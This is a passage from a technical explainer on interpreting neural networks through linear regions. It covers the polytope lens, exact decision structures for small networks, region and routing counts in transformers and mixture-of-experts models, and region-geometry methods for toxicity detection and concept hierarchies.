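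Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, argue that directions are not enough to describe a network's behaviour either. If a network were fully linear, multiplying all of a layer's outputs by the same positive number would not change the predicted class. But when they scaled up one layer's outputs in InceptionV1 for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah. The direction stayed the same, but some later neurons switched on or off.

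Black and colleagues propose using regions as the basic units, because the later layers compute a single affine function on each one. The regions are polytopes, or flat-sided shapes, in the space of a hidden layer's outputs rather than the space of images, but there are still far too many to examine individually. Black and colleagues therefore group regions with similar activation patterns. The patterns of two neighbouring regions differ in only one neuron, so their affine functions should also be similar unless the weights are unusually large.

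"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" describes an experiment in which many inputs were run through InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, and similar layer outputs were grouped automatically. Most groups had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping GPT-2's inputs by activation pattern alone produced, for example, a group for "http" and "https" and another for words that describe patients in medical trials. GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so its on/off patterns correspond only approximately to regions.

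These groups show that nearby points tend to have related meanings, which someone who prefers directions to regions would also expect. In a harder test for directions, Black and colleagues extracted 64 of them from one layer of GPT-2 with a standard method and found that they mostly kept the same meaning across many regions. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against the strongest version of their proposal.

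They also predicted more region boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes are further apart, so they calculated a boundary density by dividing the number of neurons that changed state by the distance between the two layer outputs. In a trained InceptionV1, this density was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger in layers closer to the output. In an untrained network, the density was not higher between classes.

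Their third prediction was that, as they scaled a layer's outputs up or down, the predicted class would change where region boundaries were dense. This was only partly right. The region boundaries were densest about halfway between the original outputs and zero, even when the researchers started from random noise. But the class also changed often when they scaled the outputs up, although there were few region boundaries there. This is possible because a decision boundary can run through the middle of a region.

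### Directions without regions

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, questioned whether regions are needed. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rescale a vector to roughly a standard length each time a layer reads it. Rescaling keeps the vector's direction but may move it into another region, so Nanda expected training to favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

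According to the reply, this objection is reasonable, but a network can have both regions and directions. If all boundaries pass through the origin, scaling a vector never takes it across one, and each region is a set of directions. Two further points in the reply were that regions matter only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain, and that each layer is still nonlinear even if rescaling favours directions.

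Nanda answered that interpreting directions does not require the network to be linear. Researchers can interpret the directions before and after a nonlinear step, then study how the step turns one set of features into the next. He gave his own analysis of a network that performs modular addition as an example. He added that every ReLU network has regions, even with random weights, so their existence does not show that they are a useful way to understand the network.

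A small example supports his view. The distance |x − y| equals ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). One neuron measures how far x exceeds y, and the other how far y exceeds x. A network that adds up this distance for 20 separate pairs of numbers has 40 neurons and 2^20 regions, over a million, one for each combination of which number in each pair is larger. Yet the whole network can be explained in one sentence about a single pair, because it treats every pair the same way. Listing the regions hides the fact that the pairs do not affect each other.

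Grouping regions has the same difficulty. Another reader asked how grouping would identify what photographs of sunny days have in common and combine that with a duck. The authors agreed that their groups do not break combinations of features into parts. They suggested looking for directions in the space of activation patterns, but expected these directions to interact, so simply adding them would not always work.

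The case for regions is stronger when a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then have to overlap, and a ReLU can remove the interference between them by staying off. Whether it stays off depends on which other features are present, so a list of directions is not enough to predict the output. Black and colleagues expect a good explanation to need both directions and regions, but they are unsure whether the benefits of using regions outweigh the drawbacks.

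### Rewriting small networks exactly

If a network is small enough, one can write its whole function as a decision structure, like the decision tree for T, that keeps every region. Schlüter and colleagues did this for two networks trained on a continuous version of "exclusive or", which takes two inputs between 0 and 1. The output should be near 0 at the corners where the inputs are equal and near 1 at the other two. The function |x − y| meets these conditions and needs only two neurons, but training failed on networks much smaller than the one they eventually used.

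With both networks in this form, Schlüter and colleagues could subtract one from the other to get a third structure, about twice as large, that describes exactly where the two differ. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. When the outputs were converted into yes-or-no answers with a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed mainly along the lines that separate the two answers. A comparison on test points could have missed a small area of disagreement.

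The drawback is size, since a decision structure can be exponentially larger than the network. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, applied the method to digit classifiers with five layers of ten neurons. Using all 784 pixels worked only for quite small networks, so they first compressed each image to a few numbers, each a weighted sum of all the pixels. They then described the network's behaviour only in a small neighbourhood of one image:

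| Numbers per image | Accuracy | Nodes in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784 (no compression) | 91% | not reported |

The 51-node structure describes the inputs near an image of a 9 and shows exactly which of them the network gets wrong. Nolte and colleagues used it to find an almost identical image that the network classifies as a 5.

Schlüter and colleagues consider such structures transparent because people can generally understand decision trees, but these are easiest to understand when they are short and test familiar things, such as whether a patient has a fever. A person could work through 51 nodes but hardly 4,600, and each test checks whether a weighted sum of all 784 pixels exceeds some number. The structure predicts the network's answer for every input it covers, but it does not identify any feature, such as a loop or a stroke, that makes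 the image a 9.

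## Networks that are not piecewise linear: transformers and mixtures of experts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. With ReLU, the feed-forward networks alone would be piecewise linear, but the whole transformer is not, so it has no exact linear regions to list.

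### Components that curve everywhere

Most language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It gives 0.84 at z = 1 and −0.16 at z = −1, where ReLU gives 1 and 0. By z = 5 the difference from ReLU is about a millionth, but the slope never becomes exactly constant. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one through a similar curve and multiplies the results. Replacing that curve with ReLU would not make SwiGLU piecewise linear, because the product of two weighted sums is quadratic.

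Normalisation steps divide each vector by a measure of its size, the square root of an average of squares, so they are curved functions too.

In attention, each token has a query vector q, which the model compares with a key vector k_j for every token j in the text. If there are N tokens, token j receives the weight

p_j = e^(q·k_j/τ) / (e^(q·k_1/τ) + … + e^(q·k_N/τ))

where q·k_j is the sum of the products of matching entries and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. This formula is the softmax function. The output is p₁v₁ + … + p_Nv_N, where v_j is a third vector, the value of token j.

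If softmax attention has two tokens, one with key and value 0 and the other with key and value 1, its output for a scalar query q and temperature τ is 1/(1 + e^(−q/τ)). This is an S-shaped curve with no straight section. Su and Liu (2026) note in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* that softmax attention is generally not affine on any open set of queries.

### Letting each attention head pick one token

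Lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper. For q = 1, the output in the example is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step from 0 to 1 at q = 0, and attention copies the value of the token with the highest score.

Su and Liu use this limit to recover regions that can be counted. If the keys stay fixed and only the query varies, each key has the highest score in at most one cell of the query space. The cells have flat sides because q·k₁ > q·k₂ is a linear inequality in q. Some keys have no cell. For example, with one-number keys −1, 0 and 1, the scores are −q, 0 and q, so the middle key at best ties with the others.

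A layer usually has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with different keys. One head makes at most N cells, so H heads allow at most N^H combinations of highest-scoring keys. The dimension d of the token vectors also limits the number. All the boundaries pass through the origin, since scaling a query by a positive factor does not change which key scores highest. With d = 2, each head cuts the plane into at most N wedges, and eight heads with 100 tokens together make at most 800 wedges, far fewer than 100^8.

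For L layers, Su and Liu show that the maximum number of regions grows in proportion to

N^(min(H, d−1)·L)

as the text gets longer. For 12 layers with eight heads each and large d, this is N^96, so doubling the length of the text multiplies the maximum by about 2^96. The network that achieves this growth folds its input in every layer, like the ReLU networks with exponentially many regions.

The result applies to a simplified transformer:

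- The temperature is zero.
- The keys are fixed, and only one query vector varies.
- There is no normalisation, and the feed-forward networks use ReLU.
- The numbers of dimensions, heads, layers and feed-forward neurons stay fixed while N grows.
- For the upper bound, no region may collapse onto a boundary of a later layer.

The second condition is especially restrictive because changing the text in a real transformer changes both the queries and the keys. Their products are then generally quadratic in the input, so the boundaries would curve even at zero temperature.

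Su and Liu also compare the simplified attention step with real softmax. The token with the largest weight is the same at every temperature, so the cells remain, although the output now varies within them. If the winner's score exceeds all others by at least δ, the output differs from the winner's value by at most

D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ)

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with distance from the cell boundaries.

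How useful this is depends on how far the winning token leads the others. With 1,000 tokens and τ = 1, a lead of 10 limits the error to about 5% of D. With a lead of less than 6.9, the bound exceeds D and gives no information, because an average of the values is never further than D from the winner's value. The cells therefore describe a head well only when it concentrates on one token instead of averaging over many.

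### Expert routing as a real branch

Many large language models do contain branches that resemble if-statements. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them:

```
for each expert i:  score[i] = w[i] · x + b[i]
S = the k experts with the highest scores
return the weighted sum of expert[i](x) for i in S
```

This is top-k routing. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) reports that the standard router in recent open-weight models is a single linear projection like this one, and that only the selected experts run. Unlike a ReLU, a router therefore determines which parts of the model are computed.

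DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, which allows more than 4 × 10^14 selections in a single layer (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025, *The power of fine-grained experts*).

The selections in successive layers form a route. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 24 layers that each select 4 of 16 experts. Each layer allows 1,820 selections, so a token has 1,820^24, or about 1.7 × 10^78, possible routes.

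Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, extend the count to the regions inside each selection. Let N now be the number of experts, k the number selected, H the number of hidden neurons in each expert and d the number of inputs. For one layer with many more active neurons than inputs, they give a maximum proportional to

C(N, k)(kH)^d

The first factor is the number of possible selections of experts. The second comes from Zaslavsky's formula, since the selected experts together have kH neurons. The bound assumes a linear router, ReLU experts and boundaries in general position. It also omits the softmax weights that usually multiply the experts' outputs, which would make the function nonlinear within each region.

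In large models, most of the regions come from inside the experts. The experts of Gu and colleagues have 768 hidden neurons each, so a selection of four has 3,072, and the input has 1,280 numbers. If these neurons used ReLU, Zaslavsky's formula would allow more than 10^900 activation patterns for each of the 1,820 selections. Expert selections therefore divide up behaviour much more coarsely than activation patterns do.

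### Which selections are possible

Not every router can produce all C(N, k) selections. If the scores are w_i·x, without biases, a router can select a given group only if a hyperplane separates the group's weight vectors from all the others. For example, if d = 2 and five weight vectors form the corners of a regular pentagon, a router with k = 2 can select only pairs of neighbouring corners, which are 5 of the 10 pairs. Other arrangements of five vectors may allow more pairs, but never all 10.

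All selections are possible for any number of experts if k is at most d/2. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes the construction behind this result. It gives each expert a different number t_i and the weight vector (t_i, t_i², …, t_i^d). An expert's score is then a polynomial in t_i, and the entries of x are its coefficients. To select a particular group, one can use the polynomial

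−(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² … (t − t_k)²

where t₁ to t_k are the group's numbers. It is zero for these experts and negative for all others. Its degree is 2k, so x needs at least 2k entries. The constant term can be dropped because it adds the same amount to every score.

When more than d/2 experts are selected, some selections are impossible if enough experts remain unselected. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) derives the same limit from Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that no flat boundary separates.

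This affects an example from Su and colleagues, in which the network has five inputs and the router selects four of 16 experts with five neurons each. They multiply 1,820 selections by 21,700 regions per selection to get 39,494,000. But with d = 5, a router without biases can make every selection of k experts reachable only up to k = 2. Biases act like one extra dimension and raise this limit to at most 3. Some of the 1,820 selections are therefore impossible, and the true maximum is lower than 39,494,000. Their claim that the bound is tight requires every selection to be reachable, so it needs a condition on the dimension.

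Large language models easily meet such a condition. The router of Gu and colleagues has 16 experts and 1,280 inputs, so it can set each expert's score independently, just as a ReLU layer with more inputs than neurons can produce every pattern. This makes all 1,820 selections possible in each layer. The figure for all 24 layers is only an upper limit, because each layer's input depends on the layers before it.

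A router can also use its selections fairly evenly. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet prove that, with enough dimensions, some router gives at least a ninth of all selections at least half the average share of inputs each. This result requires inputs spread evenly in all directions, which the vectors in a trained model need not be. Su and colleagues calculate that inputs clustered far from the origin cover only a tiny range of directions, so a random router without biases uses very few of its selections.

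### How many routes models use

Gu and colleagues recorded the routes of 7.18 million tokens, noting only the highest-scoring expert in each layer. There are 16^24, or about 10^29, possible routes of this kind, and the tokens followed 6,263,708 of them.

The 7.18 million tokens that Gu and colleagues sampled took almost nine distinct routes for every ten tokens. That is a redundancy ratio of 0.13 on the measure that He and colleagues used for image classifiers, where 0 means that every input has its own region. Gu and colleagues correctly conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the 10^29 possible routes, but a sample of this size could not have covered more than a tiny fraction of them. A larger sample would probably reveal many more routes.

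A second experiment gives better evidence that a model can manage with few routes. Gu and colleagues trained a model whose neighbouring layers share a router, found its most frequent routes after 1.25% of the training and allowed only those from then on:

| Routes allowed | Average accuracy on test tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% |
| 100 | 48.18% |
| 500 | 48.86% |
| no limit | 48.71% |

Five hundred routes worked as well as an unlimited number. A person could read a list that short, and some routes have recognisable uses, such as handling punctuation, people's names or verbs like "said". However, a router with fixed random weights reached 45.12% in a related comparison, so these tasks may not be very sensitive to routing. A token's route also isn't enough to work out what the selected experts compute.

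Other measurements concern single layers. Mixtral-8x7B selects two of eight experts for each token, so 28 pairs are possible. On a sample of web text, *CRISP* (2026) found that the most common quarter of these pairs handled over 60% of tokens, while the least common 29% handled under 10%. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), most pairs of experts were rarely selected together, but the largest overlap between two experts grew with depth. In layer 2, at most 38% of the tokens sent to one expert also went to the same second expert. In layer 18, the maximum was 70%.

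The pattern also depends on how much text one examines. In the first layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, *MoE-Beyond* (2025) found fairly even use of all 64 experts across 122 prompts, but very uneven use within a single prompt. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) looks for a "standing committee" of experts that the router selects in nearly every subject area. If a committee of three experts always filled three of DeepSeek-V3's eight places, the number of possible selections would fall from 4 × 10^14 to about 8 × 10^9.

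A model that uses many different selections of experts may still have a simple explanation. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet imagine experts for three topics and three languages. A router that selects one expert at a time needs nine, one for each combination of topic and language, while a router that selects two needs only six. To understand the second model, one would study the six experts and how their outputs combine, rather than nine separate cases.

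### Outputs that jump

Unlike a ReLU neuron, whose output is zero where it switches, an expert usually has a nonzero output when the router replaces it with another. Suppose that experts A and B are tied for the last place in the selection. Whichever one the router picks receives the same weight p, so switching from A to B changes the layer's output by

p · (B(x) − A(x))

Unless the two experts agree at x, the output jumps there, as a program's output can. A tiny rounding difference can then noticeably change the output if it switches which expert is chosen in a near-tie.

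Jumps also make it harder for an algorithm to move from region to region, because crossing a boundary can abruptly change the input to all later layers and therefore the selections they make. As with ordinary software, the algorithm would have to rerun the rest of the model to find the new route.

### Discrete tokens and the generation loop

The region counts assume that the input vector can vary continuously, but a language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The smaller model of Gu and colleagues has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so before the first attention step, ignoring position information, a token's vector can take only about 32,000 values in a space of 1,280 dimensions. Attention increases the number of possible vectors, but that number is still finite for texts of a given length because there are only finitely many such texts.

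There are 32,000^10, or about 10^45, sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. A single layer with ReLU experts could have more than 10^900 patterns, so almost none of them would contain a ten-token text. The number of possible texts reaches 10^900 only at about 200 tokens, and most of those texts are gibberish. A region count can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of cases that occur. Listing all possible texts instead would require no geometry, but that list is also far too long to write.

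A language model also runs repeatedly, because it produces one token at a time:

```
repeat until the end marker or the length limit:
    scores = model(text)
    next = choose a token using scores
    text = text + next
```

Each pass produces one of up to 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens. A prompt leads to only one of them if the model always picks the token with the highest score, but can lead to many if the model picks at random according to the scores. The number of program paths is finite because the length of the answer is limited.

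Choosing a token is a discrete branch even if every layer is smooth. A slight change in the scores can change which token is chosen, and all later passes then start from a different text. A proof about a single pass therefore doesn't cover a whole answer. To cover one, it would have to follow the generation loop, where each token can take up to 1.7 × 10^78 expert routes in the model of Gu and colleagues.

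### Uses of region geometry in language models

Researchers can use information about regions without counting them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) uses it to detect toxic text. The method runs a text through a language model, calculates seven numbers per layer, and feeds them to a simple classifier. Four of the numbers summarise how many feed-forward neurons are on for each token, and three summarise how far the tokens' vectors are from the nearest boundary. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 224 numbers per text.

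The activation function in Llama 2 is smooth, so Balestriero and colleagues treat each neuron as a ReLU that is on with a certain probability. They draw boundaries where this probability is one half, although no formula changes abruptly there.

They measured performance by how often a toxic text gets a higher score than a harmless one. On a collection that included ordinary documents with toxic sentences inserted at random, their classifier scored 99.2% and the best of six existing detectors scored 82.1%. Part of this gap may be because they trained their classifier on examples from the same collection, while the other detectors were ready-made. On an established competition dataset, the seven features with a stronger classifier scored 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the best competition entry.

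The on/off states and distances thus contain useful information about a text. But the method reduces thousands of neurons per token to seven numbers per layer, so it does not identify which region a token occupies. Balestriero and colleagues expect such coarse summaries to work for broad distinctions like toxicity, but not for detailed tasks like predicting the next word.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start with the model's last step, which computes a score for each vocabulary token as an affine function of the final vector. These scores divide the space of final vectors into flat-sided cells, one for each token that can have the highest score. The division is exact even if all the earlier layers are smooth. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category, such as "pet", as a union of cells.

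They use the cells to look for hierarchies among concepts. If the last step has no biases, one token "dominates" another when it scores higher than the other even at the other's own weight vector. This criterion correctly identified 73% of the relations among animal words in the small language model Phi-2, compared with 56% for an earlier method and 51% for random vectors. It was less reliable for abstract words. For terms about cognition in the smaller Pythia-70M, it was right 45% of the time, less often than random vectors.

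Ma and Wolfinger also extend the cells back to earlier layers. They take a token's vector from the middle of the model and run it through the remaining layers, but let it attend only to itself. Attention then becomes linear, and only the feed-forward networks make the function nonlinear. They approximate smooth activation functions with small ReLU networks, so that the function has linear regions again, and label each region with the token the model would predict from it. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector for "is" starts in a region with one label, and attention to the other words moves it to regions with different labels.

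A label may not apply to a whole region, because the highest-scoring token can change inside it, as the answer did in the classifier based on T. The label is more accurately a property of the individual vector, and we can calculate it just by running the model, without finding the region's boundaries.
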